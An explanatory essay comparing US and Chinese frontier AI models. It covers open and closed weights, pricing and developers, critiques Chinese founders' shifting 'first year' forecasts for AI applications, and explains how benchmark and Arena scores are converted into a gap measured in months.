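# The United States and China in frontier AI models, and the claim that applications are at "year zero"

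## Foundation models, applications and the companies that build them

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. American companies have so far built the best ones, and by most measures Chinese companies are some months behind. Chinese models usually cost much less to use, and many are free to download. People disagree about how much the American lead matters, partly because most people use models only through products built on them, such as chatbots and programming tools.

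A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many different tasks. Chinese sources usually call it a "large model". It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the rules for calculating with them. The developer starts with random numbers and has the model repeatedly guess the next piece of a text, called a token, across a large part of what people have written, including computer code. After each round of guesses, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

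That first stage, pretraining, produces a model that has wide knowledge but is poor at following instructions. In a second stage, post-training, the developer uses examples and practice tasks to teach it to follow instructions, write working programs and use tools. A developer can repeat post-training without redoing pretraining, and so can release a new flagship after three months. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in October 2026, is a further post-trained version of July's Kimi K3, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

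Developers like to advertise a model's number of parameters, but this is a poor guide to its ability. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its M4 model has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion, or about 2.4 per cent, are active per token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active part largely determines how much computation each token requires. A smaller model can also outperform a larger one. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that in its own comparison its 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3, a model about five times its size, on several tests.

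A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given date. A frontier model may be only average a year later.

### Chips, models and applications

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Training takes a great deal of it before the model earns anything, and each answer the model gives takes more. Both training and running models depend on specialised chips, the best known of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers have turned in part to domestic ones. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese-made processors. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026), an article in Yicai, reports that MiniMax used Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890, a chip from Alibaba's T-Head unit, in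 training M4.

An application is a product built on a foundation model for a particular use. When a user types a request, the application typically adds instructions and relevant documents and sends everything to the model. It then uses the model's response to show text, change a file, or run a program and send the result back to the model for another round. The company that makes the application doesn't need to have trained a model itself.

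Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Users discovered this when Composer 2 launched. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, quotes Cursor's co-founder conceding that it was "a miss" not to have mentioned this from the start. Programmers paying for Cursor's product had not been able to tell from using it that the underlying model was Chinese.

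Most application companies rent their model and pay by the token. In July 2026, according to Gordon, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The difference in total cost may not match the difference in token prices, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job. Alibaba, for instance, said that Qwen4-Max does more work with fewer tokens than its predecessor, and that the average cost of a task on an internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

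An application that works for hours on one project also repeatedly sends the model the same files. Model developers can store the results of the first reading and charge less for later ones. DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1-Flash was $0.15 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.003 per million tokens of stored input, a fiftieth as much, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). For a coding tool, that discount may matter more than the headline price.

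Users pay for applications, application companies pay for models, and model developers pay for chips. Some companies operate at more than one of these levels. OpenAI also runs an application, ChatGPT, so it competes with some of the companies that rent its models. Alibaba designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Qwen models and sells its own applications. It is also an investor in Moonshot.

### Open and closed models

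Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. A company can install a copy on its own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the company's own material. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access through its own products or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) links the American preference for closed models to the income from subscriptions, business licences and charges per token.

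Journalists and developers often call these models "open source". The term is somewhat misleading, since a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data. The licence determines what users may do with the weights. Zhipu told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 15 June 2026 that it would release its GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Caijing's *智谱推出最新一代旗舰模型GLM5.2* (2026), and DeepSeek chose the same licence for V4.1-Flash. The MIT licence is permissive and allows commercial use.

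With open weights, an application company pays for machines and electricity but contributes nothing to the developer's research. It also has more control over its access to the model. In June 2026 US officials briefly cut off some users outside the United States, and foreign nationals, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Nobody can cut off a company from a copy it already holds. Z.ai, as Zhipu calls itself abroad, announced GLM-5.2 a few days later and emphasized the contrast.

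The size of the models limits this freedom in practice. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Many companies therefore rent an open model from a third party that hosts it. Airbnb said in a statement quoted by Gordon that it used a limited number of Chinese models, all of them open, and ran them through "approved U.S.-based service providers".

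Most leading Chinese developers have published their models openly and most leading American ones have not, but there are exceptions. OpenAI has released open-weight models, though not its best, and ByteDance has kept most of its models closed. Alibaba, whose earlier flagships were open, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and said that smaller versions of the series would follow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Gordon had noticed in April of that year that Alibaba and Z.ai were releasing some new models as closed models, at least at first, and suspected that the reason was pressure to earn money.

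### The developers

Three American companies matter most here. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models, which include the Mythos, Fable and Opus lines. Google develops Gemini and can put it into its existing search engine, phones and office software.

The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory attached to a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models matched American ones on what the company said was a tiny training budget. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. According to Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. The model's release in July 2026 unsettled stock markets.

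Zhipu, also known as Knowledge Atlas, makes the GLM models. Its international brand is Z.ai (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). Zhipu and MiniMax have both listed their shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax earned 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China.

Two of the Chinese developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, are large internet companies that added AI to an existing business. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Qwen4-Max replaced it as the flagship on 16 November. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs Doubao, the most-used AI app in China, which had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February 2026. On 23 June, ByteDance added its Seed 2.1 models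 to Doubao and its coding tool TRAE and began selling them to other companies, according to *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, DoNews, 2026). Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan also train large models.

The table lists the releases that matter most for comparing the two countries, along with the newest Chinese models.

| Release | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open weights |
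| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected organisations |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open weights |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Open weights |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed |
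| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open weights |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Open weights |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open weights from November |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Subscription at launch |
| December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | API at launch |

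A model's release date can be ambiguous, and a difference of a few weeks matters when the gap between two countries is only months. Moonshot showed Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, but the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face only in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that Zhipu first offered GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service. Developers also revise models under nearly the same name. Five weeks after V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek replaced it with a stronger version called V4.1 Flash-1017, which TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) dates to 17 October.

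### Two questions

Launch announcements are little help in judging how far apart the best American and Chinese models are. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max came near the top of coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Its own charts, as Stan reports them, put the model slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one such test, by 75.7 to 74.2, and well behind it on another, by 48.5 to 59.6. These results could be cited either for or against the claim that China has caught up.

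Officials in Washington tend to think that the gap between American and Chinese models decides who gains from AI, on the view that whoever controls the most advanced systems will probably dominate militarily and economically. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist who spoke to DW, thinks that for 98 per cent of customers a difference of one or two per cent is not worth paying ten to twenty times more. Graylin's percentages are a rule of thumb, and he assumes that the models are that close. But his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a cheaper model is good enough for most products, a country could trail in models and still do well from applications, and so could a company like Cursor, whichever country its model came from.

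## The "year zero" claim and the argument for applications

Graylin's argument that most customers don't need the best model has been common among Chinese founders since 2023. They add that Chinese companies should concentrate on applications, because that is where they can win. In making this case, they have often announced that a particular year would be the first in which people and companies really put AI to use.

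The Chinese word for such a year is *yuannian* (元年), from *yuan* (first or original) and *nian* (year). In imperial China it meant the first year of a reign or era. Executives and journalists now use it for the year in which an industry gets going, and the usage is too common to be credited to any one person. Chinese analysts, for example, called 2023 the *yuannian* of large models, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush to build them.

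The Chinese word originally meant the first year of a reign, so "first year" is the literal translation and "year zero" a freer one. In English, "year zero" can suggest that nothing before it counted, while the Chinese word means only that something is beginning. In February 2026 Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the startup 01.AI, talked with the scholar and television host Jiang Changjian about AI agents, which are programs built on a model that plan a task and use tools to carry it out. Two websites at Fudan University in Shanghai published English texts about the conversation. In *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026), the translator wrote that 2026 was the "Year Zero for Enterprise Multi-Agent Deployment", meaning the year companies start using several agents together. *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (Lee, 2026) uses "First Year"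 in the title and "Year One" in the text.

### Zhou Hongyi's case for specialised models

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, made an early and unusually explicit version of the argument. In November 2023 he thought OpenAI was one to one and a half years ahead of Chinese firms but that China could be more inventive in finding uses for AI, according to Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023). Three months later, he said 2024 might become China's "year of application", according to Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024). The English phrase could translate either *yuannian* or just *nian*.

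Zhou first conceded that it would be hard, for now, for a Chinese company to build a general model better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In an interview that November by Ren and Yang (2024), *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, he attributed this to limits on chips and data. He thought building models for particular industries suited China better than continuing to make models bigger. This assumes that the limits will last and that specialised models need much less compute and data. The second assumption is plausible, since fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a new one.

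Zhou then argued that a specialised model could beat GPT-4 in its own field. GPT-4, he said, "knows everything, yet not specialized". A model trained on a company's unique business data and connected to the software of its trade would have knowledge that GPT-4 lacks and, he said, "even hands and feet". A hospital's model, for instance, might know the hospital's procedures and be able to book a scan.

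Zhou's comparison is weak because he set a model that had private data and tools against a GPT-4 that had neither, and an application can supply both to a general model too. He offered no test results. He also assumed that the specialised model would keep its advantage when the next general model came out, but a developer who has fine-tuned an old model may have to start again on a better one. The objection mattered less within China in 2024. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) noted that Beijing barred foreign models, so a specialised model only had to beat other Chinese models to win a Chinese customer. This protection wouldn't help the same company sell abroad.

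Finally, Zhou argued that Chinese firms would catch up within one or two years once the technical direction was clear, especially when competitors published papers or released open models. He compared AI with electric cars, where Japanese companies had bet on hydrogen and hybrids and Tesla had bet on batteries. After years of development, he said, the Chinese carmaker BYD now had a chance of outselling Tesla.

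Decent evidence supports this part. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and within months DeepSeek had a model of the same kind that beat the preview on several reasoning benchmarks. But Zhou's claim requires the leaders to keep revealing their direction, and they may have moved further ahead by the time Chinese firms match their current models. The claim is also in tension with his opening concession, because if Chinese firms can catch up within two years, general models are not such a bad field for them to compete in.

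### Kai-Fu Lee on cost, Robin Li on waste

Lee's argument was mainly about price. In May 2024, when he launched an office assistant called Wanzhi, he admitted to Rai that 01.AI would be "steps behind" when GPT-5 came out. He wanted to make AI affordable, and asked whether a "giant amazing spaceship" could take anyone from Sacramento to San Francisco.

He explained the economics that December to Zhao Hejuan, chief executive of the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, in an interview that appears in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024). Lee said that a year and a half earlier, only GPT-4 had been good enough for most applications, and using it would have cost a developer $1 to $2 per call. At that price, an application with 100,000 users who each made ten requests a day would have cost at least $1 million a day to run. By December 2024, he said, the newer GPT-4o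 cost $4.40 per million tokens. If a request takes 2,000 tokens, the same application would cost about $8,800 a day. He said the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year across the industry.

This explains well why there were few applications in 2023 and why more would follow, but it is a weaker argument that China in particular would benefit. Lee's own example of a cheap model, GPT-4o, is American, and American companies can build on cheap Chinese models, as Cursor did. He based his case for a specifically Chinese advantage on low-cost Chinese models and on experience from the mobile internet, where Chinese companies were good at attracting very large numbers of users first and earning money from them later. But he conceded in the same interview that this method had "not found much use in China" over the past year. Chatbots could not yet earn enough to justify the advertising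 needed to attract millions of daily users.

Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, complained instead that too many companies were building their own foundation models. In November 2023 he told an audience in Shenzhen that "constantly redeveloping" these models was an enormous waste of social resources, according to Confino (2023), in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*. He compared a large model to an operating system, arguing that a few are enough and that developers can then build millions of applications on them, as they did when smartphones became cheap.

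He repeated the argument at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024, where he said that Chinese developers should compete in applications and not in models, as Liu (2024) reports in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*. He was blunter in Chinese, saying that a foundation model without applications is *yi wen bu zhi* (一文不值), or not worth a penny, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2024). He granted that the "war of a hundred models" had improved China's ability to catch up, but thought it had wasted much computing power. Digitimes quotes him complaining about constant "epic updates" to models and asking, "where are the practical applications?"

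Li's example of a practical application was a courier company that used Baidu's model to let customers order a delivery with one picture or one sentence. The average time to place an order fell from over three minutes to 19 seconds. This is Baidu's account of its own product, and the time saved is modest, but it is an example of a model that was useful well before Chinese developers had reached the frontier.

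Li had a stake in this argument, because Baidu had released its Ernie 4.0 model a month before the Shenzhen speech, and a company that already has a model gains if others stop making them. *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he called models and chips without applications "essentially meaningless" in April 2025, at an event where Baidu launched two new models. His position is still consistent, since he was arguing for fewer foundation models, and the millions of applications he wanted would need a few good ones.

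### The developers who chose general models

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead. He had set up the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and told DarkWaves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that its models had no direct connection with finance. In July 2024, the month of Li's Shanghai speech, an interviewer asked why DeepSeek had no applications when most Chinese developers wanted both models and applications. Liang replied that it was a period of explosive growth in technological innovation, "not in applications", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

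The interviewer mentioned the common belief that Americans are better at inventing technology and Chinese companies at applying it. Liang thought this was a habit left over from three decades in which Chinese companies had made money from other people's inventions. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people often spoke of, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed. Zhou, by contrast, had counted on fast imitation to close the gap.

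Liang also had a technical reason. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones. Weaker model design and training doubled the requirement, and it doubled again because their models learned less from the same data. Many Chinese companies were copying the design of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Liang said this was reasonable for a company that wanted a product quickly, but he thought Llama's design was two generations behind the frontier in efficiency.

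DeepSeek's research also helped people who wanted to build applications. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, whose new design cut running costs to about one yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices. Some of the low costs Lee was counting on therefore came from a lab that had declined to make applications. Liang was happy for other companies to build businesses on DeepSeek's models. When the interviewer asked about Zhu Xiaohu, an investor at GSR Ventures and a believer in the market, Liang called his position logically consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast.

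Few founders had the resources to make Liang's choice. DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips through High-Flyer and did not need to raise money. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo admires DeepSeek but rejected Liang's ranking of originality over imitation in an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He argued that DeepSeek's R1 was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1", and that very fast development "from 1 to 100" may have a greater effect. On that view, DeepSeek's success supports Zhou's claim about catching up, whatever Liang intended.

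Liang seems to have kept to his priorities. In 2026 DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercialisation, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. A transcript that purports to record Liang's meeting with investors appeared online that July, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, published parts of it in English. In it, one investor asked whether DeepSeek would make products for fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Liang's answer was nearly the opposite of Zhou's advice. He said the most sensible course was to go "all-in on a general-purpose agent", starting with coding, and that finance and medical agents should have lower priority. He added that a coding agent can do much more than code.

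Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it. But people familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that his frustration over online reports of his remarks was one reason DeepSeek paused its next round of fundraising. If the transcript is accurate, Liang agrees with Robin Li that far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, and he expects three or four to remain in real competition.

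Other developers also kept working on general models. In January 2026, the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen and a principal researcher from Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit described in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do.

### What stronger Chinese models did to the argument

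Zhou's opening premise, that Chinese developers could not yet beat GPT-4 with a general model, was soon outdated. DeepSeek's early 2025 models matched American models newer than GPT-4, and the Chinese flagship models of 2026 are far better than any of those.

In November 2024 Zhou recommended specialised models because China was short of chips and data. The following March, in *2025 a crucial year for AI applications*, Zhou (2025) argued that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap and dispelled concerns about chips, and that 2025 would be the year of AI applications. That month China Daily reported his view that China was turning from a "follower" into a "leader" in AI. Zhou had given much the same advice from nearly opposite premises. The two positions are consistent, since a country can have good reasons to work on applications whether its models are weak or strong, but the change in premises suggests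 that the size of the gap was never essential to his argument. His remaining reason, the variety of Chinese industries in which companies can use AI, would apply whether or not Chinese models trailed American ones.

Better Chinese models also make it harder for a company that trains a specialised model to compete, because any rival can download a strong general model and give it the same tools. Lee's own company, 01.AI, changed its business accordingly. It had introduced its own large model, Yi-Large, in May 2024. By November 2025 it had "pivoted" to building on whichever open model was best, whether from DeepSeek or Qwen, Lee told Bloomberg in an interview reprinted in Tencent News' *彭博社专访李开复*. He thought this was prudent for small companies, since a startup was unlikely to raise even a tenth of what OpenAI could.

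The plan works only as long as someone else pays for the models and publishes them. Lee expected Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu to keep paying because AI is fundamental to their main businesses. Even if they do, they may not keep publishing the models. Stan reported that in November 2026 Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights, so an application company that wanted the best Qwen model had to pay for access to it.

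### The claim as a forecast

By 2026, forecasts that named a year had begun to focus on agents. At a forum in Chongli early that year, Zhou predicted that 2026 would bring the era of ten billion agents, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎剧透360将发布“短剧智能体” 用户输入剧本即可生成漫剧大片*. In November 2024, Robin Li had said that foundation models were ready and that applications were about to shine like stars, but he gave no year (Xinmin, 2025). Lee's forecast was the most specific. In September 2024, he told an investors' forum that by early 2025 applications would spread much faster in China than in the United States, according to NBC DFW. The table lists these forecasts in order.

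| When | Who | Year named | What was to happen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Zhou Hongyi | 2024 | A "year of application" for AI in China | Global Times |
| May 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 2024 | An "explosive" year for generative AI applications in China | Rai |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Early 2025 | Applications spread much faster in China than in the US | NBC DFW |
| November 2024 | Robin Li | None ("about to") | Applications break through | Xinmin |
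| December 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 2025 | Consumer and business applications both take off | Sun |
| March 2025 | Zhou Hongyi | 2025 | The year of AI applications | Zhou |
| Early 2026 | Zhou Hongyi | 2026 | The era of ten billion agents | Huanqiu |
| February 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee | 2026 | Companies start using several agents together | Lee |

Most of these forecasts are hard to prove wrong because someone is always starting to use AI for something, so almost any year can pass for a first year. Lee's September 2024 forecast is the easiest to test because it has a date and a comparison, but it is unclear whether to count products, users or money. The forecasters also disagreed about what would count as success. Lee expected applications with huge numbers of daily users. Robin Li called that a trap, a way of thinking left over from the mobile internet, and preferred applications that were "super capable"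 even if fewer people used them.

Judged by what the same people said later, the early dates were wrong. In the autumn of 2024 Wang Hua, co-chief executive of Lee's venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, told China Entrepreneur that investors were anxious because they had put in a lot of money and applications were slow to take off. In spring 2025 Zhou told a forum for engineering doctoral students that the years before 2025 had been about building models, and that their use in industry began in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎清华论坛谈AI发展趋势*. That was a year later than the start he had first announced. At Chongli he moved the date again, describing 2024 as a year of chasing large models and 2025 as a year of transition.

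In August 2025 Zhou said that large models lacked "hands and feet" and could not do work directly, and that AI would be a toy if it stopped at that stage, according to Huanqiu's *360周鸿祎使用自动驾驶分级解析AI Agent的五个级别*. In February 2024 he had said that specialised models could have hands and feet. Lee told Bloomberg in November 2025 that agents were real but "not yet mainstream".

It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2026 in the same way. In May, Lee told a business audience that companies had moved beyond trying AI out and were rebuilding their core operations around it, according to Huanqiu's *李开复给CEO划重点*. That would be quick progress, since he had named 2026 as the beginning only three months before. But 01.AI sells agents to companies, so his word isn't enough to establish the claim.

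The year keeps moving for several reasons. The forecasts have shifted from applications in general to agents and then to groups of agents, and each can have its own first year. Better models also make earlier ones look inadequate. In May 2024 Lee expected an explosive year, but by December he was saying that developers were only then starting to see good models as affordable. The forecasters also have a commercial motive. Lee's May 2024 forecast came with the launch of Wanzhi, and Zhou used his Chongli speech to announce an agent that turns scripts into short animated dramas. When Lee told a San Francisco conference that 2026 would be the year of agents, the journalist Alastair Goldfisher asked in a headline, "Haven't We Heard That Before?" (Goldfisher, *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*).

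Use can grow steadily even if the predicted starting date keeps moving, because each year may look like the real beginning compared with the year before. The forecasters were too early and too vague, but that is a smaller fault than being wrong about the direction.

A better forecast would specify a measure in advance. An example would be that by a given month a larger share of Chinese than American companies will be paying for an AI application and using it every week. Zhou's claim about specialised models needs a separate test, in which a specialised model and the best available general model get the same documents and tools, and people in the trade mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If the general model did as well, the extra training would have added nothing. The private data, which Lee called a company's moat, might still be valuable, but its owner could use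 it with any good model, Chinese or American.

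## How a gap between models is turned into months

Zhou Hongyi's 2023 estimate of OpenAI's lead over Chinese firms was a personal judgement. Researchers now usually measure the gap. They choose a set of benchmarks and combine each model's scores into a single number. They then find when the best American model first passed the best Chinese model's current score, and count the months since.

Each step involves a choice that can change the answer. In July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 6.1 months behind, depending on the index and the counting rule.

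### Putting different tests on one scale

No single benchmark can track several years of progress. A test no longer separates the good models once they all score nearly 100 per cent, and a very hard test doesn't separate the older models because they all score near zero. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trade-off. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, it can only distinguish between models with abilities near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, there are few questions at each level and the results are noisy. Analysts therefore use many benchmarks, but few models have taken all of them, and a plain average would favour a model that had taken mostly easy ones.

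Item response theory deals with this problem. Researchers developed it for educational testing, where students often sit different exams, and it estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together. The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

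expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the benchmark's slope, and e is the constant 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score rises as ability increases. Epoch compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model whose ability rose from 140 to 150 would go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty, but it becomes uninformative sooner.

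An example with invented numbers shows how the method compares two models that have no test in common. Suppose an American model has taken only a hard test, scoring 50 per cent, and a Chinese model has taken only an easy test, scoring 73 per cent. A third model has taken both, scoring 62 per cent on the easy test and 18 per cent on the hard one. Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1. Rearranging the formula, with p for the score, gives:

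C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

The third model's ability is therefore about 5 points above the easy test and 15 points below the hard test, which makes the hard test 20 points harder. If the easy test's difficulty is 140, the hard test's is 160. The American model scored 50 per cent on the hard test, so its ability is also 160. The Chinese model's 73 per cent puts it 10 points above the easy test, at 150. The American model is 10 points ahead, although its raw score was lower. The formula also predicts that the American model would score 88 per cent on the easy test and the Chinese model 27 per cent on the hard one.

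Epoch estimates the slopes and difficulties together with the abilities, using only the benchmark scores. It makes no assumptions about how ability relates to a model's developer, release date or training compute. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90 per cent interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included.

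The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time.

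A lead in points can also be converted into months. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 10-point lead in the example would equal about eight and a half months.

A single scale assumes that general ability is largely one thing, so a model that does well on some tests will tend to do well on others of similar difficulty. Where this is false, the index averages over real differences in what models are good at. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that describes the method, and some DeepMind researchers collaborated on it. The index ranks DeepMind's models, but Epoch says the index is its own independent product. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also uses item response theory but chooses its own tests.

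### Ratings from votes

Arena, a public website, ranks models by asking people which answer they prefer. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From a large number of votes, Arena calculates ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

This is the same kind of curve as in item response theory, with a rival model in place of a test. Only the difference between the two ratings affects the result.

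In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026). Stanford HAI's annual survey, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent, which is the 39-point difference as a share of the lower rating. It concludes that the gap between the two countries' models has "effectively closed".

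A lead of 40 points means a win rate of about 56 per cent. It is also less than 3 per cent of a rating of about 1,500, but that percentage is of little use for judging ability because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any predicted win rate, and the American lead would then be 8.4 per cent. *General capability*, an essay about charts of AI progress, gives the example that 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C isn't an absence of heat.

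The win rate is informative, but it depends on what people ask. If two models both handle most everyday requests well, the votes will be nearly even, even if one model is far better at the hardest work. Kimi K3, for example, scored 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an Arena ranking for the visible part of websites, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. That lead implies people preferred K3's work about 57 per cent of the time. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39 per cent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90.

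### Looking backward and looking forward

Suppose the best American model scores 160 and the best Chinese one scores 153. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American model scored 153. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to reach 160. Most published figures are backward-looking, since the forward-looking gap depends on assumptions about future progress.

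The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve at the same rate. If the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, it was at 153 six months ago. At the same rate, Chinese developers would also need six months to reach 160, but they would need eight months at 10.5 points a year and four at 21.

A new American model also affects the two gaps differently. If an American developer released a model with a score of 170 tomorrow, Chinese developers would need a much higher score to catch up, but the backward-looking gap would stay the same because the date on which an older American model passed 153 would not have changed.

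Even the backward-looking gap depends on how an analyst counts. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Counting from the weaker American model gives a longer gap than counting from the stronger one. An analyst can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and compare the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they reflect a longer record, but notes that they can hide a sudden change of pace.

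Epoch AI has used a different rule, which it describes in an analysis of data up to December 2025. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts the time since the leading American model was last no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. It then averages these gaps over all the days.

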